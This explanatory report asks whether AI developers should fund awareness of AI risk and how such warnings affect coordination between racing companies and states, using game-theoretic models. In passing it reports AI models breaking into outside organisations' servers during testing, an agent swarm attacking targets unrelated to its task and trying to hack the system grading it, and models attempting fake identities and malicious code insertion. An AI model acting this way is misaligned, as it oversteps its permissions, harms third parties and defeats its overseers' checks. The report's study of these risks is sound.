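# Whether AI Developers Should Invest in Public and Government Awareness of AI Risk, and How Awareness Affects Coordination

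## What would it mean to invest in awareness of AI risk, and what is there to coordinate?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Some of them use their money, staff time and reputation to tell governments and the public that their technology could do enormous harm. On 23 September 2026, the heads of two frontier developers gave this warning to the United Nations Security Council. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments for safeguards, ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The British foreign secretary told the Council that they were right, while the White House science adviser argued against new global controls.

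Should a developer spend resources on warnings like these rather than on making its own models safer? And do the warnings help or hinder companies and states in holding back together? The two questions can have different answers. A sincere and accurate warning might frighten a government into building faster, and rivals might still negotiate in response to a self-serving one. Altman gave the Council one reason for speaking up when he said that the most important decisions cannot be left to laboratories in San Francisco, as Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). If governments are to make those decisions, they need to understand them.

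"Awareness" here means what governments, the public, rival companies and researchers believe about AI risk, and how much attention they give it. "Coordination" means that several actors limit or change what they do on the understanding that the others will do the same.

### What a developer can spend on

Published risk reports probably take the most work. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In that edition, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what people intended. It also admitted to running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats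 with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He made his praise conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

Private briefings reach fewer people, but sooner. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was warning senior US officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Within weeks, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But a company that briefs in private also chooses who learns what. Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat* reported that,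 on a visit to Australia, Anthropic warned operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks but did not mention that Mythos was about to arrive. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune (2026) that the most striking thing about the Mythos affair was "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

A demonstration lets the audience see a capability for itself, but people tend to repeat the vivid part and drop the qualifications. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried Mythos on highly secure government computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an official who said the model identified weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had already told a Senate hearing that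 the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems".

Testimony puts a company's claims on the public record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council in July 2023. Clark (2023), *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, describes the invitation as a sign that AI policy had gone from an obscure subject to a concern of the major powers, and raises both the technology's inherent safety problems and the political power that comes with building it.

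In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published eleven days before the 2026 session, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public about them, and that it has also advocated regulation. He notes that critics have accused the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the firms they govern). He does not say how the "substantial fraction" is divided, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to informing people and how much to research that Anthropic would need anyway.

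A company that supports legislation is asking lawmakers to act on the warning. In June 2026 Amodei called for stronger accountability rules for autonomous weapons, limits on their domestic use and greater protection against governments' misuse of AI, according to ANI's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules*. A company commits itself to less by calling for tough rules in general than by endorsing a particular bill, because a bill has a text that opponents can hold the company to.

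A company can also let its staff speak publicly about AI risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected signatures for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the president of Anthropic, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind and a co-founder of xAI. Executives risk little by signing such a statement, but companies find it harder to tolerate employees who contradict them. Some people speak only after they have left. Two former Anthropic safety researchers, for example, said publicly in September 2026 that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention, as ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

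All of this competes with security and safety research for the same people and money. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer (2025) planned for a hypothetical responsible developer and ranked raising awareness first among its preparations, followed by getting ready to use AI systems for safety research, then extreme security. He scored each measure on how much safety it adds for the resources it takes, how far other developers can use it and how much it gains from an early start, and he said he held the scores weakly. The plan covers the period before AI makes AI software research at least about three times faster. During that period, the developer would also scale up its capabilities aggressively, so it would be warning about the risks while still moving fast.

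### Who hears the warning, and what they may learn from it

A warning can reach the public, officials, rival companies and researchers, and these audiences have different powers. Members of the public can vote, protest or switch to another company. Officials can make rules, pay for testing and pass the warning on, as the Treasury secretary did with the banks. Rival companies can match a safety measure or take advantage of the pause it causes. Amodei was addressing rival companies when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's most serious security incident had happened to it.

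Researchers can check developers' claims about risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument with access to material Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Few readers outside the field could have worked that out for themselves, and other audiences can now rely on METR's work.

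What people learn about AI matters as much as who learns it. They may learn that AI is dangerous, that it is powerful, or what to do about it. Developers tend to describe the danger and the power together. In one sentence of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes humanity receiving "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough to wield it. A reader can come away remembering only the claim about power.

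Two similar comparisons show how little separates these messages. Clymer wants companies to say plainly that AI may soon be able to overpower humanity as easily as a modern army would beat an eighteenth-century militia with muskets. Amodei, in his call for tougher rules, compared a country with advanced AI facing one without it to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Clymer's comparison puts everybody in the militia and so gives everybody a reason to stop, while a government that hears Amodei's can still hope to be the marines. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that on the day before the Council met, President Trump praised AI as "superintelligence" and said that the United States would reject efforts to control it. His remarks are consistent with accepting the claim that AI is powerful and rejecting the claim that it is dangerous,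 though there is no evidence that he got this view from the developers' warnings.

Clymer advises developers to explain the extreme risks, how prepared they are, and what needs to happen next. The last part often gets the least attention. If a warning leaves it out, each audience has to come up with its own remedy, and building the AI before others do is one that comes readily to mind.

### The risks, and what actors could agree on

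The warnings concern two main kinds of risk. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or creating and spreading a deadly disease. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and some concrete cases emerged in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in these cases. By Amodei's account nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and the economic damage was minimal, so it fell well short of loss of control in the full sense. He was worried because a swarm of AI agents had attacked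 targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Companies and governments could agree on several things, the most modest of which is incident reporting. At the Security Council, Altman asked for "accurate and speedy" reports and for secure governmental and private channels for sharing them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said that month that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Reporting a failure causes a company some embarrassment and may reveal some of its secrets, but it need not slow the company down.

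Common safety standards and testing require more. Amodei urged governments to agree on how to test models for misuse and loss of control, and on how to verify what a model can do. He proposes that companies accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would have employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and processes, like the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators matter for every other kind of agreement too, because competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that nobody can check.

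Pacing is much more demanding. It means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. A company that paces itself alone may fall behind. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits together, and he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the week after their first calls for pacing. Those releases are consistent with pacing, which allows progress to continue, but they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether any company is doing it.

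An international agreement could cover any of these. One of Amodei's suggestions to the Council was a shared commitment not to let AI build biological weapons. Such a commitment would have to include governments that distrust each other, and he lists the difficulty of verifying compliance as one of the obstacles.

### Why agreement is difficult even when everyone wants it

Suppose two bakers on the same street both want Sundays off. If both close, their customers buy bread on Saturday and neither loses trade. If only one closes, the other gets the Sunday customers.

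Now suppose that the bakers care more about trade than about rest. Each reasons that opening will win customers if the other closes and keep the customers she has if the other opens. So both open, and they end up with the same sales as before and no day off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-party choice in which each does better by racing (here, opening) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A promise to close does not help, because each baker gains by breaking it. They need something that changes their incentives, such as a bylaw with a fine.

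Two other bakers value a free Sunday more than the extra trade they could win by opening alone, but neither wants to stay shut while the other takes her customers. Each will close if she expects the other to close, and open otherwise. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player does best by showing restraint if she expects the other to do the same. The bakers can both close without a fine if each is confident that the other will. Without that confidence, they can stay open every Sunday for years although neither wants to.

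When a whole street of shops faces the first pair's problem, it becomes a collective action problem, in which each actor does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes how AI companies could face such a problem. One company cuts safety spending to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, so they cut too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. Some collective action problems benefit outsiders, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because people outside the industry bear much of the harm.

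The argument holds only if coming first brings a large advantage, and Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers do better than pioneers in many markets. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made failures expensive for the companies themselves. Officials are therefore an important audience, because they can make carelessness more expensive for every company at once.

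Askell and colleagues also loosened the usual definition of a collective action problem. An older version requires that not cooperating be in each actor's interest "regardless of what others do", as in the prisoner's dilemma. Theirs requires only that it be in each actor's interest given what that actor expects of the others, so it also covers an assurance game in which everyone expects the others not to cooperate. This matters for warnings because, if AI companies are in such a game, better information about one another's intentions could be enough for them to cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would not be.

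They list five conditions that favour cooperation: trust between the parties, large gains from cooperating, small losses for a party that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large losses for everyone if all cheat. If people believe a warning about AI's danger, it affects the last condition. A message about AI's power may also raise the gains from cheating.

Trust often depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a customer tells each of the second pair of bakers, separately, that the other would love to close on Sundays. Each now knows what the other wants, but neither knows that the other has heard the same about her, so each may still fear that the other will open as a precaution. If the customer tells them together, that doubt disappears. An official who receives a private briefing, like those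 on Mythos, cannot be sure who else has had one. At the Security Council, the American and Chinese representatives attended the same session, so each government knew that the other had heard the warning, though it could not tell from that whether the other believed it.

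## When does knowing about a shared danger make rivals hold back?

The bakers knew what a Sunday's trade was worth, but AI developers have to guess both the value of winning and the size of the danger. A warning affects their race by changing those guesses. A simple numerical model shows how much the guesses have to change before developers hold back. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real risk.

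### A race between two developers

Two developers each decide whether to race or to take care. The prize is worth V. A developer that races against a careful rival wins all of it, and two developers that take the same course split it. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each of them L, no matter who caused it. If both take care, there is no disaster. If one races, the probability of disaster is r₁, and if both race it is r₂, which is higher. The expected payoffs are:

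- Both take care: V/2 each.
- One races: (1 − r₁)V − r₁L for the racer and −r₁L for the careful developer.
- Both race: (1 − r₂)V/2 − r₂L each.

Restraint can hold only if a developer that expects its rival to take care has nothing to gain by racing. Its expected payoff from taking care, V/2, must therefore be at least its expected payoff from racing, (1 − r₁)V − r₁L. This simplifies to r₁ ≥ V / (2(V + L)). If the prize is worth 10 and each developer loses 40 in a disaster, the risk of disaster when one developer races (r₁) must be at least 10%.

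Suppose that both developers put the risk at 5% if one races and 7.5% if both do. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Then a warning persuades both of them that the true figures are 12% and 18%. Racing against a careful rival now yields 4, while joint restraint yields 5, so the dilemma has become an assurance game. Each developer does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race.

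| | Before the warning (V = 10, risks 5% and 7.5%) | After the warning (V = 10, risks 12% and 18%) | After a warning that also raises the prize (V = 30, risks 12% and 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Lone racer | 7.5 | 4 | 21.6 |
| Lone careful developer | −2 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Both race | 1.6 | −3.1 | 5.1 |

Compared with racing, taking care gains a developer 1 if its rival also takes care (5 instead of 4) and loses it 1.7 if the rival races (−4.8 instead of −3.1). Taking care is therefore the better choice only if the rival's chance of taking care is at least 1.7 / 2.7, or about 63%. A developer that fully believes the warning will still race if it is only 60% sure that its rival will take care.

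The 63% measures trust, one of the five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues list. The warning also removes the gain from cheating, which helps cooperation, but it makes cooperation harder by increasing, from 2 to 4.8, what a developer loses by taking care alone.

A warning of greater danger reduces the trust developers need in each other. Suppose r₂ stays at one and a half times r₁. Restraint first becomes possible when r₁ is 10%, but each developer must then be certain that the other will take care. At 15%, each needs to be only 26% sure. Above about 18%, each takes care even if it knows that the other will race, because a second racer would add so much to the danger.

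Suppose that only one developer believes the warning. The other still puts the risk at 5% and races regardless. The believer can foresee this, and even though it now puts the risk at 12%, its best reply is to race as well. Neither slows down. Both may also race if they both believe the warning but neither knows that the other does. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the warning convinced its rival, and expects an unconvinced rival to race, neither can be 63% sure that its rival will hold back, which is the confidence it needs to hold back itself.

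Heads of AI companies have described their position as something like an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Players in a pure assurance game would not need enforcement, so Amodei's remark suggests he thinks some rivals would still be tempted to race, or that he doubts he could tell whether they had stopped.

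### When the warning also raises the prize

Suppose the same warning convinces both developers that AI is more powerful than they had thought, so that winning is worth 30 instead of 10. The threshold rises from 10% to about 21%. At risks of 12% and 18%, a lone racer now expects 21.6, compared with 15 from joint restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma returns even though both developers still believe in the danger.

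The threshold depends only on the ratio of the perceived loss, L, to the perceived prize, V. A message that triples the perceived prize must also triple the perceived loss, here from 40 to 120, to keep the threshold the same. So when a sentence mentions both the danger and the power of AI, it matters which one the audience remembers.

Some writers expect governments to accept very high risks for a large enough prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought a nuclear reaction might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but his colleagues kept worrying until the first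 test in 1945, which they carried out anyway. Fear of a German bomb had partly motivated the programme.

Others think the prize in AI is smaller than racers suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". If the sceptics are right about the prize, a developer could help by correcting inflated ideas of what winning would bring, though this is an awkward message for a company raising money on the promise of its technology. Askell and colleagues include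 correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development among their strategies for cooperation.

### Published models in which danger can restrain a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar threshold in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. They modelled two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

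If a country accelerates while its rival is careful, its expected reward rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which RAND calls a "coordination game". With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, the gain is 2, so the countries can hold back together only if they think the shared cost is above 2. Even then, each accelerates if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared view of the risk, common knowledge of the danger, and ways to verify each other's commitments.

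The model also allows the race to run over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and until it arrives the countries benefit from ordinary progress. Restraint is easier to sustain when p is high and careful development yields more in the meantime, because the final prize then matters less in each decision. When the gain from accelerating exceeds c, a warning that AGI will arrive soon lowers p and makes restraint harder, even if it is meant to frighten.

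*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it built. The model expresses the harm from losing control, C, relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.

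For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck matters little, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. So a state that saw losing control as only slightly worse than winning was good would race, while one that saw it as ten times as bad would pause even if its rival didn't. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

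When one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". They also find that states are more inclined to race when they are certain they can build superintelligence. Their 15% figure is rough. It rests mainly on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes on this scale, and they acknowledge large uncertainty in such surveys.

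In these models, the players choose between two fixed courses of action. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed at any moment, which is closer to the pacing that Amodei called for. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or institutions, and it advances more slowly than a company at full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company passes the threshold, and more likely the further past it the company gets. The companies care only about profit, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

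The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with what companies earn by moving faster. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies that start level at the safety threshold cannot keep pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing by both companies is not. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are stable.

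In one example, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down when its rival never will earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep a purely profit-seeking leader racing. If the rival responds by pacing too, both companies do better than they would in a race. A company that also cared about harm to the public would pace more readily.

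In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can slow down without a government forcing them, unless capabilities are already far above the safety threshold. In that case the leader races forever, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and the wait for safety research to catch up is too long to be worth it. In this model, telling companies that they are slightly past the safe point can therefore support pacing, but telling them that they are far past it can undermine pacing.

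In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues also identify levels of risk at which states start to hold back. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. In one example with fairly mild hostility, both deploy their most powerful version whenever the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can be expected to wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too. These are best cases because they come from the safest stable outcome, which real rivals may fail to reach.

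Because danger restrains the two states, making the technology somewhat safer can backfire. In the same example, reducing the technology's risk from just above 17% to just below it raises the overall chance of disaster, because the lagging state now deploys. Larger safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, and even modest ones are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway. This matters to a developer choosing between warning people and doing safety research, because research that makes a dangerous system look acceptable without making it much safer could cancel the effect of the warning.

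### Why a greater danger may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a greater shared danger does not make rivals hold back. In the model, two rivals are already racing to deploy AGI. The leader takes nearly all of the prize if the system is safe, and both suffer the same loss if it is not. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so the size of the disaster does not change the point at which a player would rather lead than follow. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls the conditions where this happens a "suicide region", which grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

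The worked example shows where this result comes from. Suppose a second racer adds no risk, so r₂ = r₁. A developer that expects its rival to race then compares (1 − r₁)V/2 − r₁L with −r₁L. Racing is always better because the expected loss is the same either way. RAND's model shares this feature, since the countries incur c whether one or both accelerate. Tan's and RAND's models therefore give the same best response to a rival that is certain to race.

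RAND's model and Tan's differ on whether a rival might hold back. In RAND's model, two countries can avoid the harm altogether if both choose careful development, so the size of the harm matters. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because RAND's countries decide before the race begins and his players are already racing. But his players also can't choose to wait together. Each can only deploy first or be beaten to it. His result is therefore strong evidence against the hope that fear alone will make one racer drop out, but weaker evidence against an agreement to wait.

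Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once there are enough companies in the market, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains, in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors teach, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

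In this model, however, if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma of the worked example, a rival would take advantage of such a commitment. The result is different here because companies choose how fast to go, not just whether to race, and when one slows down, the others face less pressure and can do more on safety. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want common rules for the same reason. A company that races while asking for regulation is not necessarily being dishonest about the danger.

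Tan's model also suggests that a warning can make the developers who take it most seriously move faster. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival has only an 80% chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 40 for the developer, it has an extra reason to go first worth 4, which is the ten-point difference multiplied by 40. If a warning doubles the loss it expects from a disaster, that reason doubles too. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A company that warns of the danger while presenting itself as the careful one could strengthen the premium in every company that believes itself to be the careful one.

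### Knowing the danger and knowing the rival

An older result seems to count against sharing information at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in capability and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a winner with safety level s avoids disaster with probability s. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

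The paper's formulas can be applied to two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, with capability ranging from 0 to 2 and safety from 0 to 1. The risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that does not know either capability has less reason to take that risk. However, when hostility is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

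This "curse of too much information" concerns knowledge of capabilities. Every team in the model already knows exactly how cutting safety raises the risk, so the result gives no reason to hide the danger. But real warnings often contain both kinds of information. When Anthropic showed officials what Mythos could do to a computer system, the demonstration was also evidence of how far the company had got. A developer worried about this effect could describe a danger in detail while saying less about how it achieved the capability or how large its lead is.

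In Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, by contrast, companies do better when they can see each other's progress. They add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, companies can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, such as those from METR, to reveal internal progress sooner.

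The two results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react. If they learn that a rival is close, they can use that only to decide how much safety to give up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and adjusting, so rivals can see when a company slows down, and a company that cheats can expect a response. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether they should reveal their progress to each other.

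But more openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that decide when to stop racing for good, each suspecting that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When companies have little trust that the rival is sensible, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With a middling amount of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are stable, and with a lot of trust, endless racing between two sensible companies becomes very unlikely. At the middling level, detecting faster that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse. A company that will soon learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Speeding up detection further removes the problem.

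How far behind a rival is also affects whether it holds back. Stafford and colleagues find that the most reckless player is often a laggard close enough to win by cutting corners, especially when hostility is high. A player that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, and one that catches up can be more cautious. The close laggard is the hardest to restrain with a warning, because it may agree about the danger and still see a gamble as its only chance. In their model, reducing hostility never raises the risk of disaster.

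### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but real races have more, and each additional one makes assurance harder. Suppose a developer in the worked example faced five rivals, restraint worked only if all of them took care, and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five would take care is 59%, below the 63% needed with a single rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model many companies and find that a more crowded market shifts resources from safety to speed. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger.

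The models of international races also treat each country as one decision-maker. RAND assumes that governments steer their companies, and Roussel and colleagues concede that politicians also respond to domestic political competition. In the United States, a party facing a presidential election every four years may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later. A warning could convince a government's scientists without changing its leaders' incentives.

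The models also leave out how rivals come to share a belief. RAND assumes that both countries assess the danger in the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm it would cause as an objective fact, then argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are evidence that some people are more worried than they were. But each side's choice in an assurance game depends on what it thinks the other believes, and these sources provide little evidence of what Washington thinks Beijing believes, or the reverse.

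In most of the models, the race also has a finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be perpetual, with companies competing to stay ahead and nobody winning outright. Falling behind would then be less final, which should reduce the fear that drives the race. Restraint would also have to last for years and continue through each new AI model.

Verification is the largest gap in this work. RAND treats it as essential, and Fudenberg and Koh show the harm from delayed detection, but neither explains how an inspector would tell a careful training run from a reckless one. In the models, everyone also has the same information about how dangerous the technology is, but in practice a developer often sees the evidence first.

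## What is the case for developers giving the warning themselves?

OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck's *How useful is the information you get* cites both as examples of things people inside AI companies knew long before everyone else.

The simplest argument for developers to give warnings is that they see dangerous capabilities and incidents first, and governments and the public need to know about them in order to prepare. Other arguments rest on a duty to the people at risk, slow lawmaking, competitive pressure and the public's right to decide.

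### Developers see the evidence first

In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model they called Model 2 for coding and generating data. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders learned about the model from Anthropic's own risk report. A year earlier, Acharya and Delaney described a similar gap between internal and public models in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and it would not release that model for months.

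Buck, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to estimate what such inside knowledge is worth. His median guess is that working at a frontier developer would help him about as much as knowing today everything he would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months. He thinks the most valuable part is knowing how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how staff respond. But Buck talks to company researchers all the time, so the figure is probably too low for a minister or a voter.

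He expects the advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. It could then grow sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research, since a company with a secure lead could keep its best models to itself. By then, AI might also progress far more in two months than it does now. The argument from information is therefore likely to be strongest when companies have the most reason to keep quiet.

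Outsiders can discover some of the facts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. But an institute can only test models it has access to, which excludes any it doesn't know exist.

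Developers get the evidence first, but they may not understand it. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities. This uncertainty is a reason for developers to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### The people at risk are owed a warning

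Manufacturers generally have to warn customers about dangers they know of, and doctors have to explain the serious risks of an operation before they perform it. Both rules assume that someone who creates a risk and knows more about it than the people exposed to it owes them that information, so that they can protect themselves or refuse. AI developers also create a risk and know more about it than the public, so they owe the public a warning. Amodei accepts such an obligation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that it is "my duty as an AI leader" to keep being transparent about the risks.

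But a patient can decline the operation, while nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. Most people can do little to protect themselves once warned, so the developer also has to warn governments, which can act on their behalf. Nor does a warning relieve the developer of its other obligations, just as a manufacturer that could easily have put a guard on a saw can't usually excuse itself by pointing to the warning label.

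The duty only requires a developer to tell people what it knows about the danger, in words they can understand. A developer can meet it without paying for a campaign or supporting a bill. But the duty doesn't depend on results, so a developer would still owe the warning if it expected governments to ignore it.

### Laws take longer than new models

Congress can take several years to pass a law. In four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Amodei uses this mismatch to argue that governments must start preparing before the harm is obvious. His essay also explains why Anthropic did not ask for stricter rules sooner.

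He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or act on its own in ways that threatened humanity, but it did not know exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. He says Anthropic had repeatedly seen this problem in its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. A company can change its own rules much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

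Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Amodei thought disclosure would produce the evidence for stricter and better-targeted rules later.

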